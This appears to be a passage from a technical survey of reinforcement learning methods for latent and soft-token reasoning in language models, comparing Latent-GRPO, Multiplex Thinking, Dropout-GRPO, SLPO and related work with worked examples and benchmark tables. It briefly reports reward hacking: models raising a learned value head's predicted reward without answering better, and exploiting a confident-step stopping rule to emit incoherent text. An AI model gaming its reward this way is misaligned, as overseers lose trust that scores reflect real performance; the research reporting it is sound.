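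Latent-GRPO may also have had a weak starting point. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the published Latent-SFT result for the same Llama model as 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with 47.6% for the version that Latent-GRPO started from. On MultiArith, one of the easier sets, the published model scored 96.8%, higher than the 94.7% that Latent-GRPO reached after reinforcement learning. Latent-GRPO's final GSM8K score is still well above both Latent-SFT results.

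On Qwen, Latent-GRPO beats word-token GRPO by an average of 4.27 points with chains 3.3 times shorter. It scores higher on all three mathematics benchmarks but lower on GPQA (36.7% to 38.3%). More than half of the average lead comes from AIME 2024, where it scores 26.6% to GRPO's 16.6%, or about eight of 30 problems compared with five. The lead on MATH-500 (80.4% to 75.2%) is more reliable because that benchmark has 500 problems, but it is still only about two standard errors if the two scores are independent.

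The length limit could account for some of the AIME result. GRPO's word chains on AIME 2024 average 7,500 tokens, and its training limit was 8,192. If the evaluation used the same limit, many of those chains must have been close to it. Shorter chains are an advantage under a fixed limit, but that advantage wouldn't show that the model reasons better with soft tokens.

The pass@64 tests add Gumbel noise during decoding to vary the responses. With noise strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, Latent-GRPO solves 46.7% and 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems, respectively, within 64 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, it solves 46.7% and 53.3%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. Its best sampled result on MATH-500 is 87.8%, compared with 84.2% for GRPO. The noise lowers pass@1 on both AIME sets, so users have to choose between higher accuracy on a single attempt and solving more problems over many attempts.

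The AIME differences are five to eight problems per set, too many to dismiss easily. But the GRPO model's coverage looks unusually narrow. Zhou and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B with word-token GRPO and got a pass@1 of only 10.1% on AIME 2024, yet that model solved 33.3% of the problems within 32 attempts. The word-trained model in *Latent-GRPO* has a higher pass@1 but solves fewer problems with twice as many attempts. Part of the pass@64 gap may therefore come from the word-trained model's outputs losing variety during training.

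Independent tests of the complete Latent-GRPO method would help. Luo et al. reran several soft-token methods but not Latent-GRPO. You et al. cite it but compare their results only with its warm start, Latent-SFT.

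## Several sampled tokens averaged into one thought

A model can produce varied continuous thoughts by sampling several ordinary tokens at each step and averaging their embeddings. The average is a continuous vector, but the model already computes the probabilities of the tokens sampled to form it. This makes the method simpler than adding Gumbel noise to token probabilities, where assigning credit to the noise requires either a high-variance density or a biased substitute. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, and Tang and colleagues applied the same idea to models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in Multiplex Thinking.

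### From three draws to one thought

At each latent step, Multiplex Thinking draws $K$ tokens $k_1, \dots, k_K$ independently from the model's next-token distribution $p$. In the simplest version, the next input is the average of their embeddings, and the log-likelihood of the step is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e(k_j), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(k_1,\dots,k_K \mid x, z_{<i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p[k_j].$$

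Sampling $K$ tokens instead of one requires no extra forward passes, because all $K$ come from the same distribution. The $K$ token indices are enough to rebuild a thought during training.

Take $K = 3$ and three candidate tokens a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the draws are a, a, b, the thought is two parts a to one part b, and its log-likelihood is

$$\log 0.5 + \log 0.5 + \log 0.3 = \log 0.075 \approx -2.59.$$

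The orders a, b, a and b, a, a give the same vector, so the vector's probability is $3 \times 0.075 = 0.225$. The factor of 3 doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it drops out of both the gradient and the likelihood ratio. Losing the order does no harm here because the draws are alternatives for a single position, but it would matter if they were successive words. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised training to pack a span of words into one vector, and gives each position a different weight so that the order can be recovered.

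The amount of mixing depends on the model's confidence. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three draws agree only 16% of the time. If one token has a probability of 0.99, they agree 97% of the time. When the draws agree, the thought is an ordinary word embedding.

By default, Tang and colleagues weight the sampled tokens by the model's probabilities instead of by how often each was drawn. In the example, the weights should be $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for a and 0.375 for b. The printed formula also multiplies these weights by the draw counts, so they sum to 1.625 instead of 1, and to 3 when all the draws agree. This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the thought as a standard single-token embedding when all the draws agree.

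Reweighting makes the thought depend on the current probabilities as well as the sampled tokens. An update that treats recorded thoughts as fixed data ignores this dependence, so the simple likelihood above is complete only for plain averaging. Choosing between reweighting and plain averaging hardly affects accuracy. Over six mathematics benchmarks, plain averaging scores 31.5% with the 1.5B model and 41.3% with the 7B model, and reweighting scores 31.4% and 41.6%.

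The latent phase ends when the end-of-thinking token becomes the most probable one. Tang and colleagues rejected stopping after a run of confident steps because models learned to exploit that rule during reinforcement learning and produced incoherent text.

### Every draw gets the same credit

For a rollout with advantage $A$, the update multiplies the gradient of every draw's log-probability by $A$. If token $v$ came up $n_v$ times, the credit to its logit is

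$$A\,(n_v - K p_v).$$

If the model draws a, a and b with an advantage of 1, the credit is $+0.5$ for a, $+0.1$ for b and $-0.6$ for c. Even if only b helped and the two a's were irrelevant, the update raises a's logit five times as much as b's. Sampling b alone would have given $-0.5$ for a, $+0.7$ for b and $-0.2$ for c.

Repeated sampling corrects this. Suppose a rollout succeeds whenever it draws b at least once, which happens 65.7% of the time. The average credit over all possible draws is then $-0.22$ for a, $+0.31$ for b and $-0.09$ for c, because every successful rollout contains b, but not all of them contain a. When the draws have no effect on the reward, the credit averages to zero, since $n_v$ averages to $K p_v$. With the one-sided noise in Latent-GRPO, the credit does not average to zero in this case.

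A step adds little noise to the update when nearly all the probability is on one token. For a fixed advantage of 1, the credit to a token's logit has a variance of $K p_v(1-p_v)$, where $K$ is the number of sampled tokens and $p_v$ is the token's probability. This is 0.03 for $K = 3$ and a probability of 0.99, compared with about 3.9 for SofT-GRPO's density with five candidates. The lower variance may be why Tang and colleagues could train without the truncation that SofT-GRPO needed.

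However, averaging more draws brings the thoughts closer together, and as $K$ grows they approach the deterministic soft token. This happens even though, as Tang and colleagues point out, the entropy of the draws grows in proportion to $K$, which they describe as an exponential expansion of the space explored. If the chance of success rises linearly with b's share of the thought, the expected credit is the same for every $K$, but its variance grows in proportion to $K$. Six draws per thought would then require six times as many rollouts as one draw for an equally precise estimate. More draws help if a small share of the right token is enough to change the reasoning, as in the example where b only had to appear.

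### How much training adds to Multiplex Thinking

Tang and colleagues trained two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the DeepScaleR problems. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, 300 updates and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They trained the word baseline with the same settings. The table averages pass@1 over the six benchmarks.

| Reasoning and training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
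|---|---|---|
| Words, untrained | 29.77 | 35.77 |
| Gumbel mixtures, untrained | 30.98 | 40.27 |
| Multiplex, untrained | not reported | 40.47 |
| Words, GRPO | 30.52 | 37.73 |
| Multiplex, GRPO | 31.38 | 41.55 |

On the 7B model, trained Multiplex Thinking beats word-token GRPO by 3.8 points and scores higher on all six benchmarks. Before any training, multiplex decoding already beats the trained word model by 2.7 points. Reinforcement learning adds 1.1 points to multiplex reasoning, compared with 2.0 points to reasoning in words. Most of the lead therefore comes from the decoding method, and the exact likelihood can explain at most 1.1 points of it.

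The token limit probably contributes to the decoding advantage. Raising it from 4,096 to 5,120 tokens lifts the untrained 7B model's accuracy when reasoning in words from 35.8% to 39.6%, a gain as large as the whole lead over word-token GRPO. Shorter responses help at such a tight limit, and multiplex responses were shorter throughout training. Tang and colleagues attribute this to each thought carrying more information. Averaging may also prevent some mistakes, because one unlucky draw makes up only a third of the next input. A word baseline sampled at a lower temperature would help separate this effect from any benefit of mixing.

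The differences are larger with many attempts. On AIME 2025, the trained 7B model solves about 55% of the problems within 1,024 multiplex attempts, compared with about 40% for word-token GRPO, a difference of four or five of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, however, every method can solve most of the problems, and their solve rates are nearly equal.

Moving from one draw to two gives the largest improvement. On AMC 2023, accuracy rises from 44.7% with $K = 1$ to 49.6% with $K = 2$ and 50.7% with $K = 3$. Raising $K$ to 6 makes little further difference on most benchmarks. During training, the entropy of the next-token distribution falls by 9.4% with one draw, 5.8% with two, 6.0% with three and 7.1% with six. Multiplex training therefore preserves somewhat more variety than word training, but using more than two draws doesn't increase this benefit.

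### Averaged draws in small models

Gozeten and colleagues use the same plain average but a different likelihood ratio. They take the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual draws:

$$\rho = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{p_\theta[k_j]}{p_{\text{old}}[k_j]}\right)^{1/K}.$$

If an update changes the probabilities in the example from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, the exact ratio for the draws a, a, b is $1.1^2 = 1.21$. The geometric mean is 1.07, which stays within the clipping limit of 1.1 that Gozeten and colleagues use. They introduced the geometric mean to keep the updates for thoughts on the same scale as the update for the final answer. They refresh the old weights before every batch and update once per batch, so the ratio starts at 1 and clipping has little effect. The $K$th root then mainly divides each thought's credit by $K$, relative to the credit for the answer.

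The main test is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus sign before each of four numbers to make the smallest non-negative total. With just three numbers, 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is $-2 - 1 + 4 = 1$. The models are tiny one-layer versions of GPT-2, an early language model. GRPO, applied after supervised training on single correct chains, gave the following accuracies.

| Embedding size | Before GRPO | $K = 1$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 6$ |
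|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39.8 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 49.7 |
| 32 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 50.4 |

Ordinary sampling of one token accounts for most of the improvement. Averaging three tokens adds about four points over sampling one, but averaging six adds almost nothing or does slightly worse. Gozeten and colleagues found that the training signal fell almost to zero when $K$, the number of tokens averaged, was large. They suggest that most rollouts fail once a thought contains too many distracting tokens.

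On two logic benchmarks that ask whether one node in a graph is reachable from another, accuracy was higher with more draws. For the model that had learned from single chains, $K = 12$ raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.8% on ProsQA and from 59.6% to 74.0% on ProntoQA. With $K = 6$, accuracy was 68.2% and 62.3%, but those runs used one-tenth the learning rate of the others, so the difference may not be due to the number of draws alone. There is no result for $K = 1$ on these benchmarks either.

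Supervised training on mixtures improved ProsQA scores much more than reward did. In this supervised stage, Gozeten and colleagues used a search algorithm to find all the nodes reachable at each step and trained the model to output a distribution over them. This model scored 93.4%, and GRPO with $K = 12$ raised that to 94.2%. The model had already learned to represent many paths at once before reinforcement learning began. In the arithmetic models that learned from single chains, reward mostly reduced the entropy of the thoughts, which moved them towards single tokens.

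Their theory assumes that the model's output for a mixture of tokens is the same mixture of its outputs for the separate tokens. Under that assumption, one chain with $K$ draws estimates the final answer distribution about as precisely as $K$ word chains. But the expected distribution, and therefore expected pass@1, is the same for any $K$. Any improvement in single-attempt accuracy from averaging alone must therefore come from something outside the theory, such as a non-linear response to mixtures or a limit on length.

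A preliminary test used a larger model, Qwen3 0.6B, on GSM8K. With $K = 4$, the method scored 41.3% against 37.0% for word-token GRPO with a 160-token response limit, and 27.0% against 21.5% with an 80-token limit. The two methods tied at 96 tokens. These are single runs with at most 32 continuous thoughts and very short responses, so they are weak evidence about long reasoning.

### Random weights from a Dirichlet distribution

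Gozeten and colleagues also tried drawing the mixture weights directly from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\gamma p$. The weights average to the model's probabilities $p$, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps them closer to that average. The likelihood ratio is the density of the sampled weights under the new Dirichlet distribution divided by their density under the old one.

This likelihood is also exact, but it has the same noise problem as the Gumbel density. When a token's probability is tiny, its sampled weight is so close to zero that the weight's logarithm varies enormously. In the gradient, each such token adds a variance of about 1 to the credit of a confident top logit, however improbable the token is. Gozeten and colleagues report that training was often unstable without the scaling factor $\gamma$, particularly when many probabilities were small. Their logic benchmarks have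 a vocabulary of only 31 tokens, and the noise would be far worse with a full language-model vocabulary.

With $\gamma = 20$, Dirichlet sampling raised the smaller arithmetic model's accuracy from 39.8% to 46.3%. Sampling single tokens reached 49.0%, though the learning rates differed. For a model that started from supervised mixtures, Dirichlet sampling raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.8% with $\gamma = 10$, 90.8% with $\gamma = 20$ and 90.4% with $\gamma = 40$.

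### Mixing tokens that must differ

Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, tested two methods that usually mix just two tokens. Their Dirichlet method always takes the most probable tokens and randomises only their weights. The update uses the log-probability of a single token from the mixture, not the likelihood of the weights. If the software picked that token in proportion to the weights, the update would on average closely resemble LEPO's soft-label update.

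Their other method, Different Tokens, samples without replacement, so it never draws the same token twice. It weights the tokens by their renormalised probabilities and applies the loss to all of them. Jain and Rappazzo approximate the likelihood because the probability of an unordered set can take a lot of computation. But recording the order of the draws would make the exact likelihood easy to compute. For example, drawing a and then b from the earlier distribution has probability $0.5 \times 0.3/(1 - 0.5) = 0.3$.

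Multiplex Thinking adds up the ordinary log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, which would be wrong if they were sampled without replacement. With only two candidates, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a mixture of two would always contain both, so there would be no random choice of tokens to reward. The sum would still give the top logit a credit of $-0.8$ in every successful rollout. The approximation in the paper multiplies each log-probability by the token's probability, which changes the size of such errors but doesn't give an exact likelihood either.

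The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on ten tasks from Reasoning-Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The table shows pass@1 for the 1.5B model with ten rollouts per problem, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Words | Dirichlet | Different Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| Family relationships | 43.2 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Graph colouring | 25.2 | 36.1 | 23.2 |
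| Prime factorisation | 76.3 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Inductive reasoning (ACRE) | 38.6 | 42.5 | 41.5 |
| Colour cube rotation | 21.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| Mixed tasks | 25.1 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Syllogisms | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| Number sequences | 61.0 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
| Self-reference | 30.4 | 24.5 | 16.2 |

Different Tokens beats reasoning in words by an average of 3.2 points across ten tasks, but almost all of this lead comes from the simple integration task. Its lead on the other nine averages only 0.2 points. The Dirichlet method leads by 2.3 points across all ten tasks and by 1.0 without integration. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, evaluated on 100 problems every 50 updates, so small differences mean little. The integration lead is too large to dismiss this way. Different Tokens reached 59.3% on that task with only five rollouts per problem, well above the score for reasoning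 in words with ten.

Jain and Rappazzo speculate that mixing harms tasks that require precise, deterministic steps. The self-reference results fit this explanation, since the mixtures there contained unusually many different tokens and accuracy fell sharply. The number-sequence results fit it less well. With 15 rollouts per problem, the Dirichlet method scored 60.7% and reasoning in words scored 59.8%, so the earlier deficit may have come from unstable training.

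The best number of tokens also varies by task. For Different Tokens, going from four tokens to eight lowered accuracy on prime factorisation from 86.0% to 68.8% but raised it on colour cube rotation from 22.2% to 26.0%. On MATH-500, the Dirichlet method scored 50.5% with two tokens, 48.2% with four and 44.4% with eight, compared with 46.2% for words.

With larger models, Different Tokens still scored higher on family relationships, with 57.6% against 41.3% at 3 billion parameters and 79.3% against 73.3% at 7 billion. Jain and Rappazzo say they use mixtures mainly to widen exploration in training, and use ordinary word tokens at test time. If so, these improvements persist under hard decoding, as those from Gaussian soft tokens did.

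### Which combinations reward can reach

Averaging several sampled tokens makes a thought more likely to include a rare one. In the earlier multiplication example, a model that opens with "20" one time in fifty would include it in 5.9% of its first thoughts with $K = 3$, compared with 2% when it samples one token. But in those thoughts, "20" would nearly always make up only a third of the vector. Reward can reinforce the method that opens with "20" only if that share is enough to change what the model does next. This calculation doesn't show whether models use such mixtures to search several paths in parallel.

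Training can also find a combination that works better than any of its parts. Suppose a rollout succeeds only when its three draws include both a and b. At the original probabilities of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c, this happens 54% of the time, and the average credit is $-0.05$ for a, $+0.19$ for b and $-0.14$ for c. The update moves probability away from c and towards a more even split of a and b, which makes the successful pair more common.

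However, the model can't learn to choose tokens a and b as a pair, because it draws each token independently. Even when each has probability 0.5, all three draws will be the same token a quarter of the time, so at most 75% of thoughts can contain both. The maximum is 50% with two draws and 97% with six. Sampling two tokens without replacement removes this limit, but every thought then mixes two tokens, even when one would be enough.

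Other vectors can't be produced at all, because an average of embeddings always lies in their convex hull, the set of all mixtures with non-negative weights that sum to 1. With only the two embeddings from the Gaussian example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, no sequence of draws can produce $(1.2, 0)$. Training can move the hull by changing the embeddings, but for any given set of embeddings, a strategy that depends on a vector outside the hull can't appear in a rollout, so reward can't reinforce it.

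## Randomness for models that feed back hidden states

Hidden-state thoughts can lie outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, but they have no distribution to sample from. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues) identifies this lack of a distribution as a main obstacle to drawing several latent chains for one problem. Researchers have tried training with deterministic thoughts, randomly disabling parts of the network, and replacing the hidden state with a sampled vector.

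### Reward without random thoughts

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, tested outcome reward on deterministic thoughts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 300,000 worked solutions to grade-school problems. They then used Coconut training as a warm start, replacing each written sentence with two latent steps until the model took six latent steps and answered. They couldn't skip this stage because the base model produced gibberish when fed one of its own hidden states.

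For GRPO, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 10,000 mathematics problems. They left the latent steps out of the loss, as Yang and colleagues did in Switch-GRPO, so reward could affect the thoughts only through the likelihood of the answer. The table also includes their own method, Latent RL.

| Model | GSM8K pass@4 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, supervised | 76.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
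| Words, then GRPO | 82.5 | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| Latent, supervised | 29.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Latent, then GRPO | 24.1 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Latent, then Latent RL | 30.1 | 8.4 | 13.2 |

On MATH-500, GRPO improved pass@1 by 16.7 points for the model reasoning in words and by 0.7 for the latent model. On GSM8K, it lowered the latent model's pass@4 by 5.8 points, leaving that model 58 points behind the word model trained with GRPO. Most of that gap appeared before any reinforcement learning, when the warm start cut the latent model's pass@4 from 76.0% to 29.9%. The latent model's replies are much shorter, at about 19 tokens, compared with the word model's 216 on GSM8K and 366 on MATH-500.

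Özeren and Assenmacher offer two reasons why GRPO didn't help. GRPO normally makes useful intermediate words more probable, but the latent model has no such words. GRPO also tends to lengthen the reasoning, but here the number of latent steps is fixed. Adding steps at test time didn't improve accuracy with up to 16 steps, and accuracy fell sharply at 64.

The training conditions were also unfavourable. The latent model failed to solve 87.6% of MATH-500 problems in four attempts each. If the training problems were about as hard, most groups contained no difference in accuracy to learn from. The latent run had a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.64, while the word run had none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against backpropagated credit in general, but it shows that GRPO on a Coconut model can fail completely.

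### A learned score for each thought

Latent RL is an attempt to credit the thoughts directly. It adds a value head $v_\phi$, a single linear layer that reads the hidden state at a latent step and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Özeren and Assenmacher first trained this head on rollouts for 20,000 problems, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then froze the head and changed the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the predicted reward of its thoughts:

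$$\max_\theta \sum_i v_\phi\big(h_i(\theta)\big).$$

After each update, the method refits the value head to the actual rewards. It needs no likelihood for the thoughts and uses only one rollout per problem, because the gradient comes from the value head instead of from comparing rollouts.

Training was unstable, and both losses fluctuated. When Özeren and Assenmacher stopped refitting the head, the predicted reward rose smoothly but accuracy didn't improve. They attribute this to the head no longer matching the model as it changed, and to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise the predicted reward without answering better.

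The deterministic thoughts probably caused a more basic difficulty. The model produces only one latent chain for each problem, so the head is never trained on both a good chain and a bad chain for the same problem. It can predict rewards well just by recognising easy problems. Maximising its score could then make the hidden states for hard problems resemble those for easy ones, which wouldn't necessarily help the model solve the hard ones. To learn which thoughts help, the head would need training on several different chains for each problem.

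### One dropout mask per rollout

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) uses dropout to generate different chains. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, in a pattern called the mask, and scales up the rest. Dropout-GRPO draws one mask per rollout, with a dropout rate of 10%, and keeps it for all six latent steps, so each rollout reasons with a slightly different network. It stores the random seed and regenerates the same mask for the update. Otherwise, the update would evaluate the answer using thoughts that didn't produce it.

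With $\xi$ for the mask and $y$ for the answer, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \xi)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

Jung treats the mask and the answer together as the model's choice, with probability $p(\xi)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \xi)$. But the distribution of masks is fixed, so $\nabla_\theta \log p(\xi) = 0$ and only the answer's term remains:

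$$\nabla_\theta \log\big[p(\xi)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \xi)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x, h_6(\theta, \xi)\big),$$

where $h_6$ is the last thought. The update never makes a successful mask more likely. It changes the weights so that the rewarded answer becomes more probable under that mask, and the gradient reaches the thoughts by backpropagation through all six steps. The mask helps with discovery, but the thoughts receive only backpropagated credit.

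Suppose that two internal units contribute $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ to a number $z$, and that the model answers "102" to 17 × 6 with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With both units active, $z = 0$ and the probability is 0.5. If the mask removes $b$, the scaling makes $z = 1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and the probability rises to 0.75. If this rollout succeeds with an advantage of $+1$, the update raises $a$ by 0.28 times the step size and leaves $b$ unchanged, because $b$ was switched off. The success is evidence that $b$ is harmful, but the update can correct $b$ only through rollouts in which $b$ was active. If one of those rollouts answers "96" and gets an advantage of $-1$, the update raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.56 times the step size.

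Jung proves that when advantages are rewards minus the group mean, the expected update for a group of $K$ rollouts is $(1 - 1/K)\,\nabla J$. The proof omits the division by answer length in the training loss. Training also discards groups with accuracy below 20% or above 95%, so it optimises performance on problems of intermediate difficulty.

The proof assumes that the model samples its answers, but Jung's runs may not have done this. In the run without dropout, all 32 rollouts for a problem were identical, including their answers, so the decoding must have been greedy or nearly so. If the dropout runs decoded answers the same way, the dropout mask was almost the only source of randomness. The update would still favour rewarded answers, but it would no longer be an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

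### How much dropout recovers

Jung gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a Coconut warm start on about 386,000 examples, then ran 3,000 reinforcement learning updates. Each update used 16 problems with 32 rollouts per problem. The table shows accuracy with dropout switched off.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B before the warm start | 62.47 | 43.00 | 82.50 |
| Coconut warm start | 27.29 | 41.67 | 61.67 |
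| GRPO without dropout | 27.29 | 41.67 | 61.67 |
| REINFORCE with dropout, one rollout per problem | 25.09 | 38.78 | 57.39 |
| Dropout-GRPO | 29.01 | 44.00 | 64.67 |

Dropout-GRPO gains 1.72 points on GSM8K, or about 23 of the 1,319 test problems. This recovers only 5% of what was lost in the warm start. The gain is an average over three seeds, using the best checkpoint from each run. The training problems included GSM8K-hard, which You and colleagues describe as a variant of the GSM8K test set with larger numbers, so the model may have practised versions of the test problems. Such practice can't easily explain the three-point gain on MultiArith, which was not among the training sets.

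The run without dropout shows that the model learns nothing from identical rollouts, but it doesn't show that dropout is necessary. A better comparison would keep the thoughts deterministic and sample the answers, as Özeren and Assenmacher did. The failure of REINFORCE also doesn't show that the group baseline is essential. That run used one rollout per problem instead of 32, so if its batches contained the same number of problems, it had far fewer rollouts to learn from.

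### SLPO's approximate likelihood

Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization (SLPO), the method of You and colleagues, also uses dropout to vary the thoughts but assigns credit differently. It treats the recorded thoughts as fixed data and estimates how likely each one was. To do this, it runs the same prompt and earlier thoughts through the model $K$ more times, each with a new dropout mask, which gives vectors $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$. Their mean and average variance define a Gaussian, the surrogate policy:

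$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_k \lVert z^{(k)} - \mu \rVert^2 + \epsilon, \qquad \log \tilde\pi_\theta(h) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\lVert h - \mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the recorded thought, $d$ is its number of coordinates, and $\epsilon$ keeps the variance above zero. A rollout's score is the sum of the surrogate log-likelihoods of its thoughts, the log-probabilities of its answer tokens, and the log-probability of stopping where it did. The update multiplies the gradient of this sum by the rollout's advantage. Every thought in a rollout therefore gets the same advantage, but the direction of its update depends on its displacement from the mean.

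For example, four passes with dropout might give $(1.1, 0.2)$, $(1.1, -0.2)$, $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.9, -0.2)$. The mean is $(1, 0)$, and the variance averaged over the two coordinates is 0.025. If the recorded thought is $(1.2, -0.1)$ and the rollout succeeds with an advantage of 1, the credit to the mean is $(0.2, -0.1)/0.025 = (8, -4)$. A Gaussian with a separate variance for each coordinate would give $(20, -2.5)$, because dropout moves the first coordinate less than the second. Averaging the variances simplifies the calculation but discards this difference between the coordinates.

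The Gaussian is only a surrogate for the distribution that produced the thoughts. Because the number of masks is finite, dropout can produce only a finite set of vectors at each step, and the whole set moves when the weights change. You et al. bound the error in the expected gradient by how much the surrogate's gradient differs from that of the true log-likelihood. This bound assumes that the true log-likelihood is differentiable, but it isn't when dropout alone produces the thoughts. Jung avoids the problem by recording the mask and differentiating through the thoughts.

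SLPO's update is still sensible. The displacement from the mean averages to zero over masks, so the update moves the mean only if the displacement is related to reward. But with four passes, the estimated variance averages three-quarters of the true value (leaving out $\epsilon$), while the recorded thought's average squared distance from the estimated mean is 1.25 times what the true variance would give. So, whatever the thought was, a successful rollout tends to widen the predicted spread and a failed one tends to narrow it. At the first thought, these effects cancel on average because the advantages sum to zero.

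The surrogate takes up 24% of each training step and adds no overhead at inference. In tests with values of two, four and eight, using more rollouts per problem consistently improved pass@2, while using more dropout passes had much less effect.

### Learning when to stop

Coconut normally takes a fixed number of latent steps. SLPO adds a small stopping head that reads each thought and outputs a probability $\rho_t$ of stopping there. The probability of stopping at exactly step $t$ is

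$$P(\tau = t) = \rho_t \prod_{k<t}(1 - \rho_k).$$

Before reinforcement learning, You and colleagues train this head on four sampled chains per problem. They cut each chain at every length from 3 to 12 steps, decode an answer at each cut, and record which lengths give the right answer. The loss is the negative log of the total probability of stopping at a correct length. If $\rho$ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 at steps 3, 4 and 5, the probabilities of stopping there are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If only steps 4 and 5 give the right answer, the loss is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$.

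Outcome reward then adjusts the stopping probabilities through the $\log P(\tau)$ term in the rollout score. At test time, the model stops at the first step where $\rho_t$ crosses a threshold. Harder problems tend to get longer chains, but the correlation between difficulty and length is only 0.26 on the test set, so difficulty accounts for about 7% of the variation in length.

You et al. applied SLPO to released Coconut and CODI checkpoints (CODI teaches hidden-state thoughts by self-distillation from written reasoning). They trained the models on an expanded version of GSM8K, using the leave-one-out baseline with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows results before and after SLPO, averaged over GSM8K, GSM-Hard and MultiArith. The released models always take six steps.

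| Model | Accuracy, no dropout | pass@16, with dropout | Average steps after SLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 40.88 → 42.13 | 50.86 → 52.22 | 6.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 47.59 → 47.66 | 54.81 → 55.84 | 11.7 |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 22.29 → 25.01 | 37.06 → 41.38 | 7.6 |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 54.59 → 54.95 | 60.63 → 62.18 | 5.8 |

Pass@16 improves for every combination of model and test set, but accuracy on a single attempt barely changes for CODI. Replacing the leave-one-out baseline with GRPO's raises GPT-2 CODI's GSM8K accuracy from 42.8% to 44.4%, a larger difference than the 0.5-point gain over the released model. The GPT-2 CODI model nearly always uses the maximum of 12 steps, so its stopping head saves little computation. Supervised models that reason in words are still slightly ahead without any reinforcement learning, averaging 48.2% on GPT-2 and 56.3% on Llama.

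Some of the pass@k improvement may come from the model learning to tolerate dropout. The largest gain is on MultiArith, where Llama Coconut's pass@8 rises from 45.0% to 57.1%. Before SLPO, its pass@16 was 63.1%, so attempts 9 to 16 added about 2.3 points each. Earlier attempts must add at least as much on average, so a single attempt with dropout could succeed at most 29% of the time. Without dropout, the same model scored 41%. Dropout evidently disrupts its reasoning, and SLPO trains it under the same disruption. Measuring pass@1 with dropout before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from tolerating dropout.

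SLPO also works with soft tokens, without the stopping head. On Llama 1B, it scores 46.7% on GSM8K at pass@1, compared with 45.6% for word-token GRPO, but its pass@32 is lower, at 82.0% compared with 87.6%. The 3B model scores 32.5% on AMC 2023, ahead of LEPO's 27.0%. SLPO's score corresponds to 13 of 40 problems, while the scores of LEPO and most other baselines don't correspond to whole numbers of problems. This suggests that SLPO's score comes from a single noise-free attempt, while those baselines' scores are averages over sampled attempts.

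### Exact densities from normalizing flows

If a model samples a thought from a distribution with a known density, the thought's likelihood can be computed exactly. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with NF-CoT, which samples its thoughts as vectors instead of feeding back hidden states, and learns them from written reasoning.

First, an encoder compresses each written solution into 64 vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_{64}$. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible function with a density that is easy to calculate, then converts them into vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{64}$ that are easier to predict. The language model reads the prompt $q$ and the earlier vectors and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for the next one. The log-likelihood of the original vectors is

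$$\log p_\theta(e \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \log \mathcal{N}\big(u_i;\, \mu_\theta(q, u_{<i}),\, \sigma_\theta^2(q, u_{<i})\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial e}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for stretching. In one dimension, if $u = 2e$, the density of $e$ is twice the density of $u$. Supervised training maximises this likelihood together with the likelihood of the answer.

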